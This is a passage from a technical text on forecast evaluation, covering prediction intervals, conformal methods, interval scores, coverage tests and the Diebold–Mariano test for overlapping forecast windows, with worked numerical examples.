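In a random walk every shock is permanent. All the weights are 1, V(q) = qσ², and the interval widens with the square root of the step. In a stationary AR(1) with coefficient ρ, a shock fades by the factor ρ at each step, so ψ(j) = ρ^j and

V(q) = σ² (1 − ρ^(2q)) / (1 − ρ²)

This levels off at σ²/(1 − ρ²), the variance of the series itself. Far enough ahead, the forecaster knows only the series' usual range.

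Holt's method has the weights ψ(j) = α + jαβ, as SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* shows (with γ in place of β). A shock moves the level by α and the slope by αβ, and the change in slope adds up at every later step. The variance is therefore

V(q) = σ² [ 1 + Σ (α + jαβ)² ], summed over j = 1 to q − 1

The table gives √V(q) as a multiple of σ, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 as in the earlier turning-point example.

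| Step | Random walk | AR(1), coefficient 0.9 | Holt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 2.20 | 3.93 |
| 24 | 4.90 | 2.29 | 8.81 |

Holt's interval starts out narrower than the random walk's, because only half of each shock enters the level, but it ends up much wider.

Here β is the weight in the trend equation given earlier. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* instead uses β for the product of the two weights, which is 0.1 in this example. The textbook's closed formula, in *Forecasting with ETS models*, expects that product:

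V(q) = σ² [ 1 + (q − 1)( α² + αβq + β²q(2q − 1)/6 ) ]

Entering 0.2 by mistake makes the interval 55% too wide at step 12.

In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) warns against another shortcut, which is to use V(q) = qσ² regardless of the method. The formula holds only for a random walk. At step 24, it would make the AR(1) interval more than twice the correct width and Holt's interval little more than half the correct width.

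The factor 1.96 also needs checking, since it assumes symmetric errors without heavy tails. Errors are often skewed for positive series that grow by percentages, and Chatfield suggests working with logarithms in this case. Converting the limits of a 95% interval for the logarithm back to the original units gives another 95% interval, which is asymmetric, as it should be for skewed errors.

### Simulated paths

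Most nonlinear models have no such formula, but the forecaster can build intervals from the same simulated futures that Politis and Wu average to get a point forecast. To simulate one future, the forecaster adds a random shock to each prediction, feeds the sum back into the model as if it were an observation, and continues to step h. The forecaster repeats this many times (5,000 by default in the R function that *Forecasting with ETS models* describes). The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the simulated values at each step are the limits of the 95% interval.

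*Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* applies this to a neural network that forecasts the Canadian lynx series 20 years ahead. When several series are forecast together, their shocks may be related, so *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, from Victoria's Economic Bulletin, draws the errors for all series from the same past date.

When simulating a multi-step forecast, it is easy to forget to feed the shocked values back into the model. The curved one-step model from the first section, f(y) = 7.5 + y²/40 with shocks of +4 or −4, illustrates the effect. Starting from 10, the series reaches 6 or 14 at step 1. Feeding those values back gives four equally likely values at step 2: 4.4, 8.4, 12.4 and 16.4. If the code adds a shock to each prediction but feeds back only the prediction, the step-2 values are again 6 and 14. The range from 6 to 14 contains only half of the possible outcomes,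 although it appears to contain all of them.

Intervals built without feedback lose more coverage as the horizon grows. On a random walk with σ = 2, they stay at ± 3.9 at every step, so their coverage falls from 95% at step 1 to 67% at step 4 and 43% at step 12. In the running example, they would miss the last two actual values, 104 and 106, which the correct intervals contain.

Using a single parameter estimate for every path causes a smaller loss of coverage, at least in long series. When a random walk with drift is forecast q steps ahead, estimating the drift from n changes adds q/n times the variance of the future shocks to the forecast variance. Ignoring this error barely affects coverage with 100 changes and a horizon of 4, but with 24 changes and a horizon of 12, the true variance is 1.5 times the simulated variance, and a nominal 95% interval covers 89%.

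To include this uncertainty, the simulation must use a new set of parameters for each path, obtained by refitting the model to resampled data or drawing from a Bayesian posterior distribution. Each path must keep the same parameters throughout. If the code redraws the drift at every step, the errors largely cancel, and the extra variance in the example with 24 changes falls from 50% to 4%.

Petneházi (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, trains many networks on resampled sequences and measures the variance of their predictions. He uses another network to estimate the variance of the remaining noise. The two variances together give the prediction interval, while the variance of the networks' predictions alone would give only a confidence interval.

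Errors on the training data are also a little too small, because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to make them small. *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* (2024) corrects for this with predictive residuals, which are errors on observations left out of the fitting.

### Why standard intervals are too narrow

There is fairly strong evidence that standard prediction intervals are too narrow. *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential-smoothing models may contain only 71 to 87% of later values. If the errors were normally distributed, they were 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the formulas assumed.

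Parameter error probably explains little of this, except in short series, which Chatfield takes to mean fewer than about 50 observations. He considers uncertainty about the model's structure more serious. Analysts search through many models, keep the one that fits best, and then compute intervals as if they had known from the start that it was right. The search makes the fit look better than it is. In one set of neural networks that Chatfield describes, the standard deviation of one-step errors was typically about twice as large on test data as on training data. The ratio was larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the training data better but forecast worse.

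The choice between a stationary and a non-stationary model has the largest effect on interval width. In a short sample, an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 can look much like a random walk, but by step 24 the random walk's interval is more than twice as wide. Chatfield describes a real series that an AR(2) and an ARIMA(1,1,0) both fitted plausibly. The series then rose sharply, and the non-stationary model's much wider intervals turned out to be the realistic ones.

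Chatfield also recounts a study by Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their intervals often differed greatly, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty within the chosen model, and analysts normally count only that part. With normal errors, a nominal 95% interval based on that part alone would contain the actual value about 62% of the time.

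Changes in the process that generates the data are harder to deal with. An interval estimated before the 1973 oil crisis could have allowed for it only by luck. Outliers, skewed errors and inputs that the forecaster must also predict can reduce coverage further.

Chatfield still prefers the simple formulas, but with a nominal level of 90% or 80%, because the normal assumption is least reliable in the far tails. This seems sensible for shocks that are nearly normal. It doesn't correct for a wrong model, since an interval based on half the true standard deviation has too little coverage at every nominal level.

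### Intervals from past forecast errors

A forecaster can avoid most of these assumptions by basing the intervals on the method's past errors, which a rolling-origin evaluation already supplies. The 49 windows of the earlier monthly example give 49 errors at each step, and their spread sets the width of the next interval at that step. This spread reflects both parameter error and a wrong model, so the forecaster doesn't need to separate them. Chatfield traces the idea to Williams and Goodman, who tried it on business telephone lines in 1971.

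In 1988 Gardner computed the error variance at each step and applied Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, the 95% intervals contained 95.8% of later values. Chebyshev's 95% interval extends 4.5 standard deviations either side of the forecast, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. If the errors had been normal with the estimated variances, practically every value would have fallen inside. The lower actual coverage suggests that the variances, which Gardner took from the fitting period, were much too small, and that the extra width of the Chebyshev intervals happened to compensate.

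Using errors from outside the training data removes that problem, though such errors are often scarce. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) had 1,307 errors from forecasts of German growth, spread over 525 horizons, or about 2.5 per horizon. They therefore pooled errors from neighbouring horizons, using models in which the uncertainty grows with the horizon and eventually levels off. For a forecast made in mid-September, their 80% interval is about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 for the next.

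### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with a coverage guarantee. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and collects n absolute errors on another. For coverage of 1 − α, the half-width is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 49 errors and a 95% level, this is the 48th smallest. With fewer than 19 errors at the same level, the required rank is larger than n and the interval is infinite.

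*On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this separately to each hour of the next day, because the networks' own intervals had failed coverage tests at some hours.

The guarantee holds for any error distribution, even if the model is wrong, as long as the errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank. Time series errors are seldom exchangeable, because overlapping multi-step errors come in runs of similar values, and in a growing epidemic the latest errors tend to be the largest.

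*EMForecaster* (2025) states a multi-step guarantee for exchangeable windows and restricts it to models that output all steps at once. This restriction looks unnecessary, because a trained recursive model is also a fixed rule that turns a window of past values into h forecasts, and the ranking argument does not depend on how the rule computes them. The main obstacle is that windows cut from a single series are not usually exchangeable.

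Newer methods guarantee average coverage over the long run instead of coverage for each forecast. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. With a 10% target miss rate and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss. In multi-step forecasting, these adjustments are delayed because a twelve-step forecast can't be checked until twelve periods have passed.

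Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, describe the guarantees of five such methods and compare them on electricity prices in New South Wales. The market operator supplied the point forecasts for 15 to 60 minutes ahead, and the intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%. The table gives average interval widths in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Method | Guarantee for dependent or drifting data | Coverage at step 4 | Width at step 1 | Width at step 4 |
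|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | None | 90.7% | 38.4 | 67.8 |
| Weighted split (recent errors count more) | A limit on the shortfall, which depends on how far the data are from exchangeable | 90.0% | 40.7 | 76.6 |
| Adaptive | Long-run coverage at step 1; none established for later steps | 90.0% | 38.2 | 74.4 |
| PID control (adjusts the width directly) | Long-run coverage at every step, if errors are bounded | 88.6% | 26.2 | 81.2 |
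| AcMCP (PID plus a model of the multi-step errors) | The same as PID control | 89.0% | 34.7 | 60.1 |

Successive four-step errors share three shocks, so AcMCP uses recent errors to help predict the next one. It had the narrowest intervals at steps 3 and 4. PID control did best at step 1 and worst at step 4, where it did not use the link between successive errors. Split conformal prediction, the only method without a coverage guarantee here, had coverage close to 90% at every step. It also had the best interval score, which combines width and misses, over all four steps. A guarantee is therefore a poor predictor of which method will work best on a given series, though this test covered only one region in one month.

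Long-run coverage is also a weak guarantee. A method that gave an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would achieve exactly 90% coverage. In the New South Wales data, coverage over the latest 100 intervals moved well away from 90% at times, even though average coverage was good. Some of that is sampling noise, since coverage measured on 100 independent intervals would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

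None of these guarantees applies to the path as a whole. If the errors at twelve steps were independent, twelve 95% intervals would all contain the actual values only 54% of the time. Positive correlation raises that figure, but not to 95%. The simplest remedy is to raise the level at each step. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, criticise this as too conservative and instead adjust the widths at all steps together, within limits that preserve long-run coverage at each one. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) aims to cover the whole path. It scales the errors at each step by their recent size and combines them into one score per window, so that a single threshold covers all h steps. A hospital planning beds for the next two weeks needs this kind of interval, because demand above the range on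 even one day can leave it short of beds.

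## Interval coverage and the price of width

A forecaster who publishes 95% intervals expects about 19 in 20 future values to fall inside them. Checking this takes only a count. If each of N windows has a lower limit L and an upper limit U at step q, the empirical coverage and average width at that step are

coverage(q) = (1/N) Σ 1{ L ≤ y(t+q) ≤ U }

width(q) = (1/N) Σ (U − L)

Both sums run over the windows, and 1{ } equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) subtracts the nominal level from the coverage and keeps the sign. A result of −4 points means too few values fell inside, either because the intervals were too narrow or because the forecasts at their centres were biased. Counting the misses above and below the interval separately helps to distinguish these two causes.

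Coverage should match the nominal level, not exceed it. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts by language models, points out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. In the running example, an interval from 0 to 200 would contain all four values but be useless for planning. A grid operator that keeps enough reserve power to meet an interval's upper limit pays for more than it needs if the interval is too wide.

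Coverage above the nominal level is not always a fault. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study of 14 pre-trained models, gives the example of solar power at night. The output is always zero, so a perfect forecast has a zero-width interval that always contains the actual value.

### Scoring two intervals around forecast A

The table gives scores for two sets of 95% intervals around forecast A when the shocks have a standard deviation of 2. The constant intervals are 100 ± 3.92 at every step, and the widening intervals are the correct ones for a random walk.

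| Step | Actual | Constant interval | Score | Widening interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 96.1 to 103.9 | 7.84 | 96.1 to 103.9 | 7.84 |
| 2 | 101 | 96.1 to 103.9 | 7.84 | 94.5 to 105.5 | 11.09 |
| 3 | 104 | 96.1 to 103.9 | 11.04 | 93.2 to 106.8 | 13.58 |
| 4 | 106 | 96.1 to 103.9 | 91.04 | 92.2 to 107.8 | 15.68 |
| All | | 2 of 4 covered | 29.44 | 4 of 4 covered | 12.05 |

The scores are interval scores, also called Winkler scores, and lower is better. For a nominal level of 1 − α, so that α = 0.05 for a 95% interval, the score is

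- U − L if the actual value y is inside the interval
- (U − L) + (2/α)(L − y) if y is below it
- (U − L) + (2/α)(y − U) if y is above it

With α = 0.05, the score rises by 40 for each unit by which the observed value falls outside the interval. The constant interval misses by 0.08 at step 3, which adds 3.2 to the score, and by 2.08 at step 4, which adds 83.2. Coverage counts the two misses equally. A single window is still weak evidence, because if the series had stayed at 102, the constant interval would have scored 7.84 on average and the widening one 12.05.

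Because of the factor 2/α, reporting the true limits gives the best expected score. Raising the upper limit slightly adds to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α times as much whenever the actual value lies above the limit. This improves the expected score only if the actual value exceeds the limit with probability greater than α/2. The best upper limit is therefore the one that the actual value exceeds with probability α/2, and the same argument gives the lower limit. The table gives the expected score at step 1 if the shocks are normal.

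| Half-width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (half the correct width) | 67% | 17.8 |
| 3.92 (correct) | 95% | 9.4 |
| 5.88 | 99.7% | 11.8 |
| 7.84 (twice the correct width) | 99.99% | 15.7 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. They define scores so that higher is better, but in most of the recent work lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

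The interval score is a rescaled sum of two quantile losses. The τ-quantile is the value that the outcome y should fall below with probability τ. If u is a forecast of that quantile, its loss is τ(y − u) when y is above u and (1 − τ)(u − y) otherwise. The limits of a 95% interval are forecasts of the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. For the constant interval at step 4, their losses are 0.025 × 9.92 and 0.975 × 2.08, which add up to 2.276. Multiplying by 2/α = 40 gives 91.04 again. Many models output a set of quantiles instead of one interval, and the quantile loss averaged over the set scores them all.

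Both scores are in the units of the series, so a series with large values can dominate an average over many series. *QuantSightBench* avoids this by computing the interval score on logarithms, which requires all values to be positive. The score remains proper because taking logarithms does not change which outcomes lie below a given quantile.

Conformal methods can produce infinite intervals, which need separate treatment. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only the finite intervals and also reports the share of infinite ones. Readers need that share because a method could improve its score by giving infinite intervals in difficult windows.

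### How a good average hides bad intervals

Suppose a series is calm in 95% of windows and turbulent in the other 5%. Its forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm windows and 10 in turbulent ones. The table compares three sets of 90% intervals.

| Intervals | Calm coverage | Turbulent coverage | Overall coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
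| Width matched to each period | 90% | 90% | 90% | 4.77 | 6.0 |
| Same width throughout | 94% | 15% | 90% | 3.76 | 10.4 |
| Zero width in turbulent periods | 95% | 0% | 90% | 3.68 | 12.0 |

All three sets of intervals have exactly the right overall coverage. With a constant width, slight over-coverage in calm periods offsets an almost total failure to cover the outcomes in turbulent ones, when the user most needs a reliable range. Average width is even more misleading, because it is smallest for the least useful set. Only the interval score ranks the three sets correctly.

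Errors can also cancel across the steps of a forecast. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures calibration error as the average gap, over the nine deciles, between the level of a predicted quantile and the share of outcomes below it. When the model Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds 48 steps ahead, this error was only 0.8 percentage points pooled over all steps, but 9.8 points when calculated at each step and then averaged. The share below a quantile was off by as much as 38 points at some hours of the day, which matters to anyone who needs the interval for a particular hour. Across all 14 models and 55 datasets (counting different sampling frequencies of the same data separately), the step-by-step error was on average 40% larger than the pooled one.

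Coverage can also depend on the size of the predicted value. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Its overall calibration on that dataset looked good because opposite errors at low predictions cancelled these out. TimesFM-3's average coverage in the earlier simulation study hid similar failures in individual scenarios.

Recalibration, a common way to correct coverage, replaces each predicted quantile with another whose coverage on past data matched the desired level. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for one set of daily traffic data contained 77% of later values, and recalibration raised this to 91%. But a single correction moves the coverage of every step in the same direction, so it can't fix a forecast that covers too much at some steps and too little at others. For the hourly traffic speeds, recalibration increased the average coverage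 error per step from 10.5 to 11.7 percentage points. A separate correction for each step, like the one Brusaferri and colleagues made for each hour of the day, avoids this but has to be estimated from fewer past errors.

### Indices that combine coverage and width

Some studies combine coverage and width in an index of their own. Petneházi uses the coverage width-based criterion, where lower is better:

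CWC = w × (1 + 1{C ≤ μ} × e^(−η(C − μ)))

Here w is the average interval width divided by the range of the data, C is the coverage, μ is the nominal level and η sets the size of the penalty. Petneházi chose μ = 0.9 and η = 50, and calls the value of η arbitrary.

The formula multiplies by the width, so intervals of zero width get a perfect score of 0 even if they never contain the actual value. The index also jumps at the nominal level of 90%. If coverage falls from just above 90% to exactly 90%, the score doubles, and at 80% it is about 149 times the width. Above 90% there is no penalty and the index equals the width, as it did for all of Petneházi's intervals.

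The three sets of intervals in the calm-and-turbulent example have the same overall coverage. Any index that combines overall coverage with average width and rewards narrower intervals will therefore rank them by width alone, which gives the wrong order, whatever penalty formula it uses. The interval score avoids this because it compares each interval with its own outcome before averaging.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the interval score and quantile loss both mix calibration with sharpness (how narrow the predicted distributions are) and can simply follow point accuracy. On glucose readings, ARIMA had the lowest quantile loss of seven models but a calibration error of 14.1 points. The pre-trained model TiRex had a quantile loss 0.5% higher and a calibration error of 3.1 points.

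This is partly because quantile loss over the deciles is not very sensitive to width. If errors are normal, doubling the width of correct intervals raises this loss by only about 15%, but raises the interval score of a 95% interval by 68%. Users who care about rare outcomes should therefore score the outer quantiles directly.

Calibration error can't replace these scores. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a model that ignores the latest data and always predicts the historical distribution can be well calibrated in the long run and still be useless. It makes sense to rank models by a proper score, then use coverage and width at each step to find out why a model did badly.

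### When misses come in clusters

One-step 95% intervals should miss about five times in a hundred. Five misses in a row during a market crash are much worse for a bank than five spread over several years, because the losses arrive before it can rebuild its reserves. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised most earlier work for testing only average coverage, which he called unconditional coverage. He distinguished this from conditional coverage, which requires the chance of a miss to be α at every origin, whatever has happened before, so misses in one-step forecasts must not cluster.

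His test for clustering compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often a miss follows a hit. If the five misses come in a row in the middle of the sample, the next observation is a miss in 4 of 5 cases after a miss and in 1 of 94 cases after a hit. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better two probabilities fit the data than one, is then 23.5, compared with 0.5 if the misses are isolated. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

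When forecasts are more than one step ahead, even perfect intervals miss in clusters, because successive errors share shocks. On a random walk, after one four-step 95% interval misses, the next misses about 38% of the time instead of 5%, so the standard test would often reject them. Conditional coverage at step q rules out clustering only between misses at least q windows apart, because a forecaster making a new forecast has not yet seen the outcomes of the previous q − 1. Krüger and Plett derive the same pattern in a model of economic growth, where forecast errors are independent if the periods from forecast to target do not overlap.

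Testing every fourth window removes the built-in clustering of misses from four-step forecasts. But it leaves only 12 or 13 of the 49 windows in the earlier monthly example, and 95% intervals should miss less than once among them on average. Clustering at long horizons is therefore hard to detect without a long test period.

Christoffersen's test can also fail for one-step forecasts. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that it is unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day. The test checks only whether a miss depends on the outcome one period earlier, so it can overlook misses that recur at the same time every day. Clements and Taylor propose a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's.

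### Coverage of the whole path

Some decisions depend on every step of a forecast at once. Martinez (2019), in *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, gives the example of emergency agencies that use a hurricane's projected path to decide when and where to order evacuations. He argues that checking each horizon separately is not enough, because a path forecast predicts all of them jointly.

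Whole-path coverage is the share of windows in which every actual value falls inside its interval. In the running example, the widening intervals contain the whole path and the constant-width ones do not. If the errors at seven steps were independent, seven 95% intervals would contain the whole path with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

Persistent errors raise this figure because the misses fall in fewer windows. The table shows the effect for normal errors and how many standard deviations are needed on each side of the forecast for 95% coverage of the whole path.

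| Errors at the seven steps | Path coverage of separate 95% intervals | Standard deviations for 95% path coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 2.68 |
| Random walk | 83% | 2.49 |
| In lockstep | 95% | 1.96 |
| Any dependence | At least 65% | At most 2.69 |

A simultaneous band is a set of intervals that together contain the whole path with a stated probability. Martinez credits Kolsrud with the first methods for computing such bands, in 2007. The last row of the table shows the simplest version, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the seven steps. This makes every interval 37% wider than a separate 95% interval, although 27% is enough for a random walk.

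The forecaster can avoid the unnecessary width by using simulated paths. At every step, the forecaster divides each path's absolute deviation from the forecast by the standard deviation at that step, then takes the largest result for each path. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the multiplier. The simulated paths must have realistic dependence between steps, since shuffling the values across paths separately at each step would give the multiplier for independent errors.

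The interval score at each step is the wrong measure for a simultaneous band, because it penalizes the extra width the band needs to cover the whole path. On a random walk, a correct seven-step band scores about 10% worse than separate 95% intervals. It is fairer to compare bands by their width and how often they contain the whole path, but this takes many windows because each gives only one hit or miss. There is also little evidence yet on how simultaneous bands perform with pre-trained models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) mentions JANET, a conformal method for joint regions across steps, but notes that nobody has evaluated it on these models.

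### Calibration at longer horizons

Adler and colleagues tested five pre-trained forecasters (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on six datasets, ranging from heart rates measured every second to monthly patent counts. The baselines were ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. Over 64 steps, the calibration error of the pre-trained models was between 1.2 and 7.7 points on five of the datasets and between 15 and 26 points on patents. Calibration generally worsened at later steps, but hardly changed on hourly counts of product reviews.

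ARIMA's calibration error on the same five datasets was 13 to 20 points, but this is weak evidence against ARIMA. On simulated independent noise, where a fitted ARIMA model should be almost perfect, its average coverage over four nominal levels was 74% instead of 50%. Doubling the width of correct normal intervals would give 75%, so ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. Since its point forecasts of the noise were as accurate as any other model's, the problem is probably how the study computed the intervals. N-BEATS, with errors of 6 to 12 points, is a more informative baseline.

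The study's 256-step experiment is the most relevant to recursive forecasting. Several of these models predict a block of steps at once, add the block to their inputs and repeat. They differ in what they feed back:

- Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed back only the mean or median, so the uncertainty starts afresh with each block.
- Moirai 2.0 continues from each predicted quantile separately and then merges the results, a method called branching.
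- Toto feeds back random draws to build many separate trajectories, like the simulated paths described earlier.

The researchers applied branching and trajectories to several models with different block lengths. Every recursive forecast was overconfident, more so with shorter blocks, which need more repetitions. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, coverage was often more than 15 points below nominal. Trajectories were generally better calibrated, but may have remained overconfident because they draw each step in a block independently. Errors in a real series tend to persist, whereas independent draws partly cancel when they are fed back into the model. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without recursion, tended to be better calibrated and were not clearly overconfident.

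*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* extends the comparison to much longer horizons. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, averaged over the 14 models and the 21 datasets that have tasks of all three lengths.

| Average horizon | Pooled over steps | Average of the steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 steps | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
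| 491 steps | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| 737 steps | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 |

The error at the worst step more than doubles, partly because the largest of 737 errors will usually exceed the largest of 49. The average error over steps almost doubles, which is better evidence that calibration deteriorates. Longer horizons also tend to leave fewer windows, and the resulting noise inflates the errors at individual steps. The pooled error is less sensitive to this noise and still rises by about 70%. The comparison does not separate recursive models from the others, so it can't show how much of the deterioration comes from recursion.

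Coverage can depend more on the model than on the horizon. Even on the short tasks, the nominal 80% intervals of one model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes.

Recursive intervals can keep their coverage if they widen enough. Petneházi forecast hourly bike rentals with a recurrent neural network and aimed for 90% coverage. The one-step and recursive intervals both contained 94% of the test values, but the average width was 143 rentals for the one-step intervals and 372 for the recursive ones.

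## Testing whether a gain over a baseline is real

In the running example, forecast B beats the naive forecast, but only over a single window. To judge whether such a gain is real, we need to know how much it varies from window to window, which is hard to estimate because the windows overlap.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard test uses the loss differential, which for window t is

d(t) = loss of the baseline − loss of the model

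The loss can be squared error, absolute error, an interval score or any other measure that gives one number per window. A positive d(t) means that the model did better. In 1995 Diebold and Mariano proposed dividing the average differential over N windows, d̄, by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/N), with V = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(h−1)]

Here γ(0) is the variance of d, γ(k) is the covariance between differentials k windows apart, and V is the long-run variance. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and there are many windows, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

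The formula includes the covariances because even an ideal forecast's errors share shocks when their windows overlap. On a random walk, the naive forecast's seven-step errors k windows apart share 7 − k shocks, so their correlation is (7 − k)/7, which reaches zero at k = 7. An ideal h-step forecast's errors are uncorrelated at lag h and beyond, so the sum stops at h − 1.

Suppose 86 seven-step windows give an average loss differential of 3 with a standard deviation of 10. If the windows were independent, DM would be 3/(10/√86) = 2.78, which is clearly significant. But suppose the differentials have the same correlations as the errors above, which happens under squared error when the two forecasts always differ by the same amount. The six covariances then add to 300, V is 100 + 2 × 300 = 700, and DM falls to 1.05.

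In small samples the estimate of V is too low on average. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

√[ (N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N ]

and comparing the result with a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. With 86 windows and h = 7, the factor is 0.924, which lowers the statistic in the example to 0.97. With the 49 windows and twelve-month horizon of the earlier monthly example, it is 0.77. The correction doesn't replace the covariances. An analyst who left them out and applied only the factor would get 2.57 and still report a significant gain.

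*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts of inflation with those of a traditional economic model, is typical of current practice. It uses squared errors, covariances up to lag h − 1 and the small-sample correction on 204 to 208 forecasts. It describes its variance estimate as "Newey–West-type", which usually means giving covariances at longer lags less weight. The correction was derived for equal weights, so it may not work as intended with this estimate.

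To test a score over the whole horizon, the analyst should average the losses within each window, so that each window contributes one loss difference. Treating the 86 × 7 = 602 step errors as separate observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) applies the same idea to daily forecasts by averaging the loss differences within each test month and testing the monthly averages, which have little autocorrelation.

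### What overlap costs

Overlap matters just as much for directional accuracy. On a driftless random walk, a forecast that always points up has an expected MDA of 50%. If 86 seven-step windows were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/86) = 0.054, and an MDA above about 59% would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But the actual directions k windows apart have a correlation of (2/π) arcsin((7 − k)/7), which is 0.66 for neighbouring windows. Including these correlations raises the standard error to 0.12, the same as for only 16 or 17 independent windows, and raises the significance threshold to about 70%.

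The loss also depends on the forecasts. If a model's predicted direction changed at random from one window to the next, its hits would be independent despite the overlap, and 0.054 would be correct. Most models fall in between, because their predicted directions come in runs.

Dependence between windows affects coverage less. For correct 95% intervals seven steps ahead on a random walk, the standard error of empirical coverage over 86 windows is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the windows were independent. The 86 windows therefore give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and an empirical coverage of 89% is quite compatible with correct intervals.

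The simplest remedy is to keep only windows spaced h steps apart. With 86 origins and a seven-step horizon, this leaves 13 windows. The standard error of the MDA is then 0.14, not much worse than with all 86, although the result depends on which origin comes first. Thirteen windows are too few to test coverage, because intervals that cover only 90% of values would still contain all 13 a quarter of the time.

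A block bootstrap uses all the windows. The analyst randomly draws blocks of consecutive windows, with replacement, until the sample has 86 windows, like the original, then computes the measure on them. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the measure varies. The blocks should be at least h windows long, since shorter ones break up most of the correlation. Even blocks of seven lose some correlation where they join, and would give a standard error for the MDA of about 0.10 instead of 0.12. The same procedure works for coverage, relative error and interval scores. For direction, the corrected Pesaran–Timmermann test is an alternative.

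### Negative variance estimates

The estimate of V can be negative, which makes DM impossible to compute. Suppose four two-step windows have loss differentials of 3, −1, 3 and −1. Their mean is 1, their variance is 4 and their covariance at lag 1 is −3, so V = 4 − 6 = −2. This can happen because the variance plus twice the sum of the sample covariances at all positive lags is always zero, so a sum that stops at lag h − 1 can be positive or negative.

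Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. For six-step forecasts with independent errors, it was negative in 42% of samples with 8 windows, 22% with 16, 8.5% with 32 and 1.7% with 64. In a simulation modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation, with 21 forecasts twelve quarters ahead, it was negative about a third of the time.

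Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the difference automatically significant. Harvey and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. The table shows how often each method wrongly found a difference between equally accurate six-step forecasts with strongly correlated errors. This should happen 10% of the time.

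| Method | 16 windows | 32 windows | 64 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| If negative, call the difference significant | 27.7% | 18.7% | 13.6% |
| If negative, call it not significant | 15.6% | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| If negative, use only γ(0) | 20.8% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| If negative, use Bartlett weights | 21.8% | 17.3% | 13.5% |
| Always use Bartlett weights | 31.2% | 23.6% | 18.8% |
| Always use the periodogram | 11.8% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

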